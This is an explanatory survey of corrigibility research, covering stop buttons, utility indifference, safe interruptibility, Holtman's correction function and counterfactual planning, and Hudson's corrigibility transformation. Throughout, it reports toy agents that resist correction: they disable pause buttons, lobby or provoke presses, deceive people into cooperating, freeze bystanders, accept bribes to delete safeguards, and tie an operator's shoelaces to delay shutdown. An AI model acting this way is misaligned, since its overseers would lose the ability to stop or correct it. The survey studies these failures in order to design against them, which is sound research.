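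In this model, the robot has already committed to obey once the person has confirmed the order, so the result concerns how long an obedient robot would hesitate. Heitzig and Potham also argue for obedience itself, on the grounds that a robot that never obeyed would make some of the person's goals unreachable. But the same reasoning allows exceptions. In another of their examples, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can otherwise reach about 100 goals, a far-sighted robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person will take it at each step is below about one in a million.

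The model of shutdown has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either. Suppose a person can reach *y* goals while the robot is active and *x* goals while it is paused. A working pause button adds one more, because pausing the robot is itself something they might want. The robot expects to spend a share *p* of its time paused. For one person, and with the simplest choice of parameters, the 2026 proof implies that the robot prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled if

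$$\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+1}+\frac{\gamma p}{x+1}<\frac{1}{y}$$

Each fraction is a penalty for having few goals within reach, and *γ* is the robot's discount factor. With *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and *γ* = 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects people to pause it less than about one-eleventh of the time.

The condition is harder to meet if the person depends on the robot. Even if the person would pause the robot only 1 per cent of the time, it disables the button when they can reach fewer than about 49 of the 100 goals without the robot's help. The 2025 paper gives this threshold as about 1 goal, which would make disabling the button very rare, but the formula in the later proof doesn't support that figure.

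The later proof has a problem of its own, because it introduces *x* and *y* as bits and then calculates with them as though they were numbers of goals. If they are bits, the condition becomes

$$\gamma p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)<1$$

A robot whose help was worth 10 bits would then keep the pause button only if people used it less than about 0.1 per cent of the time. On both readings, the robot is most likely to disable the button when people rely on it most. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution addresses a similar danger, that an agent will make itself too useful to switch off.

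The robot leaves the destroy button working in fewer cases because the button's effect is permanent. With *y* = 100 and *p* = 0.01, even if the chance that the person would press it is only 0.001 per step, the robot leaves it working only if the person could reach at least 92 goals without the robot.

A more basic limitation is that the robot in this model always increases the person's power while it is active. It treats a button press as a random interruption, never as a sign that it has made a mistake. But people want a stop button mainly for when the robot is wrong about how much it is helping. To discourage the robot from making people dependent on it, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people. This assumption might also give the robot a reason to keep its buttons working, though they don't analyse that case.

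### Power the robot gains along the way

A robot that increases human power can end up with more power than the people it helps. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot gives them those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay the next box. If people could read four of the ten labels in each box, they would have 20 switches after five boxes and the robot would have 30.

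The robot has no reason to use its own switches unless doing so helps people later. For example, it would flip them all if the next box opened only after it had done so. If some of the switches could destroy the world, soft maximisation would be dangerous, because the robot would have some chance of flipping one by mistake. A robot that took this risk into account would eventually stop opening boxes.

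Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a robot's power is a problem if human power grows with it. It is a problem for correction because the robot gains more ways to prevent anyone from stopping it, even though the person may also have more switches than before.

The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people must each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a chance of 1/6. Someone who expects the other to refuse will cooperate, since 1/3 is better than 1/6. The robot gets both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will refuse. With *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = 1, this reduces the sum in its reward formula from 10 to about 3.6, so it prefers the deception. The people in the example benefit, but a corrigible agent is not supposed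 to manipulate its overseer even for the overseer's benefit.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to language models that suggest code. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

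The method cuts off a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each *token* (a word or piece of a word) after the cut. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the continuation so far. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.55, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

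This works as an estimate of empowerment because a predictable action carries little information. If the next token is easy to guess, the programmer's choice of it can't reveal much about how the program will turn out. But unpredictability gives only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name may be hard to guess and still make no difference to what the program does. The method therefore identifies text that isn't worth a person's time, but it doesn't show that the text left to the person matters.

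Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The language model that wrote these solutions also played the human in the main simulation. On 554 new problems, the simulated programmer produced more correct programs with Empower-trained assistants than with any of the alternatives, which included assistants trained to suggest 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random number of tokens. With the smallest assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate was more than twice that of the best alternative.

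A study with 18 people compared Empower with an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Participants tried both assistants in random order without knowing which was which.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
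| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not significant. The study can't show how much of the benefit comes from the empowerment objective, because people may prefer any assistant that interrupts less and writes less. The simulations are better evidence on this point, since they included trained assistants that also made short suggestions.

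### When helping one person hurts another

The robot with the key and the coding assistant each had only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander each try to reach goals while walls and boxes block their way, and an assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, then measured how the bystander's empowerment changed. They used *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information given how someone actually behaves, instead of the maximum over all the ways that person could behave.

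For comparison, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it directly. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened across 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
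|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander tried to move near the user.

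Yang and colleagues suggest that the large gap in the last row comes from how the two assistants treat the bystander's movements. The assistant that infers goals treats them as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant already allows for them, because it calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random. The baseline may also explain part of the 27 per cent. An assistant acting at random presumably sometimes freezes the bystander too, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to do no worse.

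They also prove that the bystander loses power overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere, but this theorem adds little to the experiments.

To stop the assistant from disempowering the bystander, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding it for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no obvious way to decide what the weights should be. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

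Heitzig and Potham's formula would count the bystander as another person and give extra weight to whoever had less power. Their simulation had only one person, so it didn't test this.

### Did anyone test whether these agents accept correction?

None of the three experiments gave anyone a way to stop or retrain the agent while it worked. The programmers could reject a suggestion, but the editor then discarded it, and the assistant had no way to resist. The experiments measured how helpful the agents were and, in the grids with a bystander, how that help affected the bystander.

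The experiments in which assistants froze bystanders come closest to testing correction, because the person entitled to correct an assistant may not be the person it serves. For example, a company's security team might need to stop an assistant that is working for an employee. That team would be in the bystander's position, and an assistant that freezes anyone who gets in the user's way would have the same reason to freeze someone walking towards a stop button.

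A direct test would need only small changes to the world with the key. The door could close whenever the robot stopped holding it open, and the person could have a pause button that the robot could block. The researchers could vary how much of the grid lay behind the door. Heitzig and Potham's formulas predict that the robot would leave the button alone if only a few squares were behind the door, and block it if most of the grid were there.

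## Can an agent be made indifferent to being corrected?

Heitzig and Potham's robot leaves its pause button working only if doing so happens to score higher on its objective. Under *utility indifference*, the agent's rewards are designed in advance so that it gains nothing by preventing correction. Whenever the overseer corrects the agent, it receives compensation that keeps its expected total reward the same as it would have been without the correction. Stuart Armstrong described the idea in 2010, and Soares, Armstrong and colleagues analysed it in 2015.

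### Compensation for a press

In the running example, the agent's expected reward is 6 if it leaves the stop button alone and 9 if it breaks the button. The probability of a press is 0.4. If the agent receives a reward of 10 when the button is pressed, the same as for finishing the task, its expected reward for leaving the button alone rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The expected reward for breaking the button is still 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

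The amount matters. The table adds a third option, in which the agent spends 1 to alarm the overseer into pressing for certain.

| Compensation for a press | Leave the button alone | Break it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | **9** | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | **9** | 4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | **14** |

Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can give up some reward to make a press less or more likely, it will make the press less likely when the reward for shutting down is low enough, and more likely when that reward is high enough. In the example, any compensation between 7.5 and about 11.7 is safe, but only because either kind of interference reduces the agent's reward by 1. As that reduction gets smaller, the range shrinks towards 10.

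Some researchers would accept an agent that prefers to be stopped. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with shutdown as their goal. A system that could reach its own off-button would press it, and one that learned how to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm. Such a system might manipulate people into stopping it, as in the last row of the table, but the paper argues that this is not so serious. The system would still fail the requirement that an agent not bring about its own correction.

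Designers could also penalise the agent for tampering with the button. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty leaves the agent's reason to resist in place, so the agent will search for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They think running such a search is unwise even if designers expect it to fail. Compensation is more attractive because it removes the reason to resist.

In the general version, *a* is the agent's first action, *U_N* is its utility function for normal operation and *U_S* is the one that favours shutting down. After a press, the agent's score is *U_S* plus the compensation

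$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid \text{press};a]$$

The agent still halts when the overseer presses, because the compensation is already fixed by then and *U_S* decides between the remaining actions. When the agent chooses its first action, the *U_S* terms cancel:

$$\mathbb E[U;a]=P(\text{no press};a)\,\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]+P(\text{press};a)\,\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$$

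The probability of a press has dropped out. Until the button is pressed, the agent plans as though it never will be.

### Why the agent neglects its button

An agent that plans this way gains nothing by keeping its stop button working. Suppose a storm may destroy the button, and installing a guard to prevent this reduces the agent's reward by 1. If the agent installs the guard, it expects 10 − 1 = 9. If it doesn't, it expects 10, because it either finishes the task or receives the same amount in compensation. So although the agent tolerates correction, it won't install the guard, however likely the storm is.

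According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an AI with a switch between two utility functions should also want to preserve the switch and its effect, even if it can modify itself. The 2015 formula does not help achieve this aim.

Indifference also gives the agent no reason to put stop buttons on the machines it builds. If adding a button to a successor lowers the value the agent expects from 10 to 9.99, the agent leaves the button out. The construction machinery that nobody could stop, in the example from Soares and colleagues, is a case of this. The agent omits the button because it won't give up any value for a feature that matters only after a press, not because it wants to escape control.

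A different flaw comes from conditioning on there being no press, where the agent should be considering an intervention. Suppose the agent can bet on an unfair coin, with a 10 per cent chance of winning 20 and otherwise nothing. It first builds a small arm that presses the stop button if it loses. If nobody else presses the button, the absence of a press now means that the agent won, so

$$\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};\text{bet with the arm}]=20$$

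The agent values the bet at 20 and the ordinary task at 10, so it takes the bet, although the bet wins only 2 on average. When it loses, the arm presses the button and the agent collects 20 in compensation. This is an example of *managing the news*, because the agent has arranged for "no press" to be good news without making a good result any more likely. It also causes its own button to be pressed nine times out of ten, which utility indifference was supposed to prevent.

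### Four counterfactuals for one robot

Compensation is one of several ways to make an agent indifferent. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sorts them by purpose. Some methods let an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. *Effective disbelief* makes an agent act as though an event could never happen. *Seamless transition* moves an agent from one reward function to another without giving it a reason to resist or prepare for the change.

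They illustrate all of these methods with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. It can ask for identification, and a person checks one guest in a hundred afterwards. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people with wristbands. If the robot maximises its total reward for the evening, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. Each method corrects this by basing the reward on a different counterfactual or chance event.

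| Method | What the reward depends on | What this means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy counterfactual | What would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy | A guest counts as having a wristband if they would have got one from a robot that checked everybody |
| Causal counterfactual | Chance events that the agent can't influence and can't tell apart from the event of interest | Only the guests whom a person checked affect its reward |
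| Effective disbelief | What happens when a certain event does not occur | It acts as though a person will check every guest |
| Seamless transition | What the agent would have earned if its reward function had not changed | A payment between the two jobs cancels the profit from extra wristbands |

The policy counterfactual is a poor fit for a stop button. The agent's reward would depend on whether the overseer *would have* pressed the button if the agent had behaved in some standard way. The agent would have no reason to prevent an actual press, but no reason to respond to one either. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the causal counterfactual when people need control in the actual world. In the bar example, the robot can't tell which guests a person has checked, and a wristband on a checked guest proves their age. The wristband therefore still affects whom the robot serves, but the robot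 gains no reward by handing out extra ones.

Effective disbelief is the simplest method. An agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as if it thought heads impossible, because its bets affect its reward only when the coin lands tails. The size of the fixed reward doesn't matter, provided the agent can't influence the event. The agent in the running example could influence whether the button was pressed, so a fixed reward of 5 led it to break the button and one of 15 led it to provoke a press.

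Seamless transition compensates the agent for a button press, and the amount must be based on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent privately expects the finished task to be worth 14, the chance of a press is 0.4, and the designers compensate it with 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4, while breaking it is worth 13, so the agent prefers to break it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the compensation is also unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this part of its own program.

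Designers can use all these methods without understanding the reward function they are adjusting, even if the agent is more capable than its overseers. Armstrong and O'Rourke present them as ways to make a dangerous agent safer and hope later research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

### Learning from interruptions

The agents discussed so far plan using a model of the world. An agent that learns by trial and error may never represent the stop button, but it can still learn to avoid places where people tend to stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to prevent or seek further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard method, can be given it with a small change.

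Both methods keep an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target. If the agent received reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

In Q-learning, *a′* ranges over all the actions available in the new state and the target uses the best one, whereas in Sarsa *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next.

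Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a doorway, where the overseer halts it 40 per cent of the time, or by a detour. Finishing through the doorway is worth 10, finishing by the detour 9, and being halted 0. An interruption replaces the robot's next action with "halt".

- **Sarsa** averages over what the robot really did in the doorway, including the halts. It values the doorway at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and learns to take the detour.
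- **Q-learning** uses the best action available in the doorway, which is to walk on. It values the doorway at 10 and keeps going through it.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by replacing the action the robot was forced to take with one its own policy would have chosen, so the robot learns as though nobody had interfered. They also show that even an ideal agent that no computer could run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

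The doorway has the same values as the running example with compensation, 10 for accepting the interruption and 9 for avoiding it. It also has the same weakness, since a Q-learner that could give up 1 unit of reward to keep the overseer's remote control in good repair would learn that doing so gains it nothing.

The result also requires the interruption to replace the robot's action without changing the consequences of any action. If the overseer let the robot choose "walk on" and then carried it out of the building, a robot using Q-learning would learn that walking on often fails in that doorway and avoid walking on there. The proof for Q-learning concerns what the agent learns in the long run, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action, including breaking its button if it can.

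*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversary to the usual pair of agent and operator. It shows that designers must then trade off the probability that the agent eventually learns the best policy against the probability that it escapes a danger the adversary has created.

### Holtman's correction function

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman set out to repair the 2015 design. He tested his version in a simulated car factory run by an agent that can predict everything in its small world. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity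 to lobby for an earlier or later press.

Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman also tried adjusting the rewards by hand. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car was worth 1.5 after the press, and for an earlier one when it was worth 2.5. It stopped lobbying when the value was exactly 2, the value of a petrol car before the press.

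His correction function has the agent work out the right amount at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x)=V_{\text{old}}(x)-V_{\text{new}}(x)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world when the button is pressed. *V_old* is what an agent with the old reward function could expect to earn from then on, and *V_new* is the same quantity for an agent with the new one. Suppose five steps remain, and ignore discounting. Petrol cars would have earned 5 × 20 = 100 and electric cars will earn 5 × 10 = 50, so the agent receives 50 in compensation. Its total is 100 with or without the press. In the simulation, an agent with this function never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

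Holtman proves that before a press the agent acts exactly like one that has only the old reward function, and after a press exactly like one that has only the new one. The argument works backwards through time:

1. After the press, the agent's rewards are those of the new function, so it makes the same choices as an agent with only that function.
2. At the press itself, the agent also receives *f_c*. This amount doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it doesn't affect the choice.
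3. The total value of being pressed in state *x* is therefore *V_new* + (*V_old* − *V_new*) = *V_old*.
4. An agent planning before the press can replace every future press with *V_old*. What remains is the calculation of an agent that has only the old function.

Unlike the 2015 formula, *f_c* doesn't condition on the absence of a press. This matters when an agent is certain a press is coming, because the expected reward given no press is then undefined. Avoiding that condition also removes the incentive to manage the news. In a simulated version of the bet with the arm, the agent with the 2015 formula took the bet at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30 per cent. The agent with *f_c* decided by the odds alone. It was still willing to build the arm as part of a good bet, since the arm didn't reduce its reward and it was indifferent to the press.

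Holtman also disputes part of the 2015 conclusion that an indifferent agent won't preserve its shutdown behaviour. He attributes that conclusion partly to a model in which nothing could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. In his model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent can lose it. If the agent rewrote the part that applies after a press so that it would then build nothing, its current reward function would give it a total of 50 after a press (0 plus the usual 50 in compensation) instead of 100. The agent therefore has a reason to keep that part intact as long as a press is possible.

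The proof has three conditions. The agent must be able to keep its reward function from changing, and must choose to do so. Its rewards must not depend on which reward function it has. Nothing in its surroundings can depend on that either. The proof covers two of the desiderata from 2015, obeying the button and otherwise doing the normal task. For the others, Holtman relies on additional measures and on arguments about what an advanced agent would probably do.

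### What the car factory still needed

The agent neglected anything it would need only after a button press. In one simulation, an outside process was going to disable electric car production at the tenth step, and the agent could prevent this early on by building one car fewer. It did not, and after the press it soon had nothing useful it could build. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any step at which an agent with the new reward function could not earn some minimum amount of reward. The agent then built one car fewer to protect production. He also added a sixth desideratum, that the agent maintain the sensors and equipment its shutdown behaviour requires.

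With *f_c* alone, the agent was indifferent to whether a second assembly line could be stopped. The new penalty made it choose a line with a stop signal, but only because an unstoppable line would keep producing petrol cars, which count against the agent once the stop button is pressed. A line that made only petrol engines would escape the penalty. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer machines they can redirect, since the agents' plans may change. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components the cheapest to buy.

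An agent that is indifferent to the button being pressed may still have a separate reason to tamper with it. When disabling the button raised car production by 1 per cent, the agent was ready to disable it. Holtman's remedy is the hard-to-disable button described earlier. In one version, an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue with its old goal, and the agent treats a stop in the messages as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or steal the key.

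In another simulation, a visitor tried to bribe the agent with free petrol cars to delete *f_c*. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote heavy resources to protection against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites, much like an agent with a huge bonus for a working button. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because it would give in to even an implausible threat to its reward function.

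**Self-sabotage.** The compensation also gave the agent an incentive to lower *V_new*, which was calculated for an agent that has *only* the new reward function. Suppose the agent builds a device that wrecks electric car production if it ever detects such an agent. None will exist, since the real agent has the combined function even after a press. But the device lowers *V_new* from 50 to 0, which raises the compensation to 100 and the agent's total after a press to 150. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman found this loophole because he couldn't complete his proof without an assumption that ruled it out. He closed it with a second version of the function, which calculates *V_new* for an agent that the device could not tell apart from the real one.

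Even when it works as intended, indifference makes the agent plan badly for the future it will actually have. The simulated agent knew exactly when the button would be pressed, but it still stopped work at the sixth step to install an improvement to petrol car production that it never used. Holtman accepts this inefficiency for the sake of safety. He later based a separate design, counterfactual planning, on planning in such an imagined world.

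He also acknowledges that no design can be corrigible in every possible world, because something the agent can't stop might destroy its reward function. A later paper of his describes an agent that meets all six desiderata and still lobbies for other reasons.

### What indifference removes, and what it leaves

The causal diagrams of the earlier sections explain this pattern of successes and failures. Carey and Everitt describe an indifferent agent as one that plans as though its decision had no effect on the overseer's instruction. This cuts the path from the decision through the instruction to the reward, which removes the incentive to control the instruction. The rest of the diagram stays the same, so the agent may still fail to maintain the equipment for shutting down, build machines that nobody can stop, or leave the overseer badly informed. Utility indifference leads to a weak form of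 shutdown instructability only under assumptions that rule out most of these problems, for example that the agent will be able to obey regardless of its earlier actions.

A variant called *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor discussed in 2016, deals with the first two problems. The agent plans for a world where someone has set the instruction to "continue" and for another where someone has set it to "stop", and maximises the sum

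$$\mathbb E[R_N\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{continue})]+\mathbb E[R_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{stop})]$$

where *R_N* is its normal reward and *R_S* is a penalty of −*k* if the system fails to shut down. The agent can't change how much weight each world gets, so it has no reason to influence the instruction. But it does have a reason to be ready for both.

Suppose that the wire from the stop button fails with probability 0.5, and that installing a guard reduces this to 0.05 but uses up 1 of the agent's 10 points. With *k* = 20, the agent's score is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 without the guard and 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 8 with it. The agent installs the guard, and for the same reason it avoids building machines that can't be stopped.

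The incentive to seek control returns once the agent can add guards. If each further guard reduces the agent's reward by 1 and divides the risk by ten, this agent adds exactly as many guards as the earlier agent that earned a bonus of *k* for a working button. Carey and Everitt's proof that causal indifference secures obedience requires *k* to be large enough to outweigh even a very small chance of disobedience. So the more reliable the shutdown has to be, the larger *k* must be, and the more guards the agent will add.

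Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, manipulating the overseer brings the agent extra reward whether or not a stop request follows. As a side effect, some overseers who would want the agent to stop no longer ask it to. Both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer and then obey whatever request they receive. The overseer's average utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Making the agent indifferent to a stop request doesn't prevent the manipulation, because the agent does it for the extra reward and not to avoid the request.

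## Can an agent plan in an imagined world where correction costs it nothing?

To compensate an agent for being stopped, someone has to work out exactly how much reward it would lose. Koen Holtman later found a way to avoid this calculation in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which describes an agent that learns how the real world works but chooses its actions by their results in an imagined copy, where the overseer's correction doesn't affect its reward. It then takes the chosen action in the real world, where corrections do take effect. Holtman calls the real world the *learning world* and the imagined one the *planning world*.

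### Two diagrams and one decision

Suppose people can send an agent a new reward function through a terminal, and the current function counts new paperclips. In the diagram of the learning world, arrows run from the terminal's signal and the rest of the agent's surroundings to its action. Arrows also run from the action to the surroundings and the signal at the next step, because the agent can both make paperclips and type at the terminal. The agent's learning system uses a record of its observations to predict what each action leads to.

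The planning world starts from the agent's present surroundings, uses those predictions and adds a reward at every step. In an ordinary planning world, the signal at each step determines how the agent scores that step. Holtman redraws the arrows so that the present signal determines every score:

$$\text{ordinary: } I_0\to R_0,\; I_1\to R_1,\; I_2\to R_2\qquad\text{counterfactual: } I_0\to R_0,\; I_0\to R_1,\; I_0\to R_2$$

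Here *I* is the terminal's signal, *R* is the reward and the subscript is the step. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens.

| Action | Reward now | Next reward, ordinary planning world | Next reward, counterfactual planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
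| Type in the new function | 0 | 10^10000 | at most 10 |

The ordinary planner takes over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with only a 1 per cent chance of winning. The counterfactual planner makes paperclips. It also predicts that typing would change the signal, but in its planning world the changed signal doesn't affect its rewards.

The agent still obeys people because it builds a new planning world at every step, starting from the current signal. If people switch the function from paperclips to staples, it starts making staples. Holtman says this agent behaves exactly like an earlier one he designed with compensation terms. The advantage of the new method is that its diagram shows that the incentive is missing, whereas the earlier design needed dense proofs.

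A stop button works similarly. The real agent has a mode, "go" or "stop", and does nothing once it is in "stop". The planning world leaves out the mode. In the running example, the agent therefore expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it breaks the button, so it leaves the button alone, and the overseer stops it on 40 per cent of runs.

In Holtman's design, only the imagined agent maximises the reward function, while the real agent just performs whatever action the planning produces. Holtman argues that the two are confused in the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button could keep it from its goal, and remove it. His reply is sound for a machine that engineers build in these two parts, but it is less reassuring for a single trained network, which might not keep the parts separate.

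### Do ordinary planning agents already work this way?

Holtman has claimed that most model-based reinforcement learning already approximates the agent with the terminal. A model-based agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions. If programmers keep the reward function outside the learned model, the planner scores every future step with the current function and leaves out the possibility that someone might replace it. The agent then plans with the counterfactual diagram, though nobody intended it to.

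The claim seems right for agents of this kind, but it depends on details that designers often choose for other reasons. Some agents learn to predict a reward signal that comes from outside, so their model covers whatever produces the signal, including the terminal and the people at it. These agents plan like the ordinary agent in the table.

How the button stops the agent also matters. If a press cuts the power to a robot's motors, the robot will record that it chose "walk on" after a press and stayed where it was. It will learn that presses make its actions useless and plan to avoid presses. In Holtman's design, the agent's own software replaces the chosen action with "do nothing" and records that as the action, so the agent learns only that doing nothing has no effect. The paper claims more cautiously that engineers can build counterfactual planners by modifying existing model-based systems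 in certain ways.

### An agent that assumes the signal will come anyway

Designers could instead have the agent assume that a shutdown signal will arrive whatever it does, so that preventing the signal would seem pointless. A toy simulation posted in an online discussion showed a flaw in this idea.

The simulated house has a yard, a lounge, a forbidden room and a control room. An AI earns 3 points each time it works in the forbidden room and 1 point each time it works anywhere else. It loses 1,000 points if it fails to react to the shutdown signal. When it enters the forbidden room, a human operator leaves the lounge for the control room to send the signal. The AI therefore goes to the lounge first, ties the operator's shoelaces together so the operator can't move, and spends the rest of the run in the forbidden room. It still assumes that the signal will come, but that assumption doesn't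 stop it from delaying the signal.

To illustrate the difference from Holtman's design, suppose a run lasts ten turns, moving to any room or tying the shoelaces takes one turn, and an operator who is free to move needs two turns to stop the AI.

| Plan | Points expected if the signal will come but can be delayed | Points expected if the signal has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the yard | 10 | 10 |
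| Go straight to the forbidden room | 6 | 27 |
| Tie the shoelaces first | 21 | 21 |

A planner like Holtman's would use the last column. It would go straight to the forbidden room, and the operator would stop it after two turns of work. The imagined world removes the incentive to interfere only if it cuts every path from the agent's action through the correction to the reward, including the path through timing.

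### Hudson's free refusal

Holtman's method requires a planning world that engineers can alter. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the reward instead, so that the method can also work for agents that learn without a model of the world. It turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of that goal in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse corrections at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts any update sent through a designated channel and one that rejects it. An agent that wants to keep its goal no longer needs an expensive method such as breaking the button.
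2. For each action, predict the return under the original goal if the agent takes the action and rejects updates.
3. Give the agent that prediction as its reward for the action, even if it accepts updates, and add a bonus for accepting.

The new reward function is

$$R_C(s,a_i,s')=Q_G^{\pi^{**}}(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb I(i=1)$$

*a₀* is the version of an action that rejects updates, and *a₁* is the version that accepts them. *Q* is the predicted return under the original goal *G*, and *π\*\** means that this return is predicted on the assumption that the agent will keep pursuing *G*. The last term, *δ*, is a bonus that can be any positive number and applies only if the agent accepts updates. The agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect. Its discount rate is 0, so it gives no weight to later rewards.

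The table applies this to the running example with a bonus of 1.

| Action | Expected reward under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse to stop | **10** | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept | 6 | **11** |
| Break the button and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Break the button and accept | 9 | 10 |

With the original goal, the agent refuses to stop. After the transformation, it leaves the button alone and accepts correction, for a total of 11. If it could spend 1 to provoke a press, it would get 9 + 1 = 10, which is also worse. Compensation for a press had to be the right amount, but the agent gets this bonus for being willing to accept a correction, whether or not one comes, so a larger bonus doesn't make provoking a press more attractive.

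### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were guaranteed to survive updates sent through the designated channel. An agent that would act differently with that guarantee may gain by resisting updates. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. This includes a goal of making paperclips but not a goal of always wanting to make paperclips.

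Under the theorem, the agent also loses nothing, as judged by its original goal, until someone requests an update. This part of the theorem assumes that an action has the same effects on the surroundings whatever the agent's goal. The assumption fails if people treat the agent differently because of its goal, although Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. A companion result is that no other corrigible goal would serve the original goal better if the agent's goal were sure to survive updates.

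The transformed agent also has no reason to avoid actions that people might interrupt partway through. It gains nothing by tampering with its own reward function, because it receives its reward before the change takes effect.

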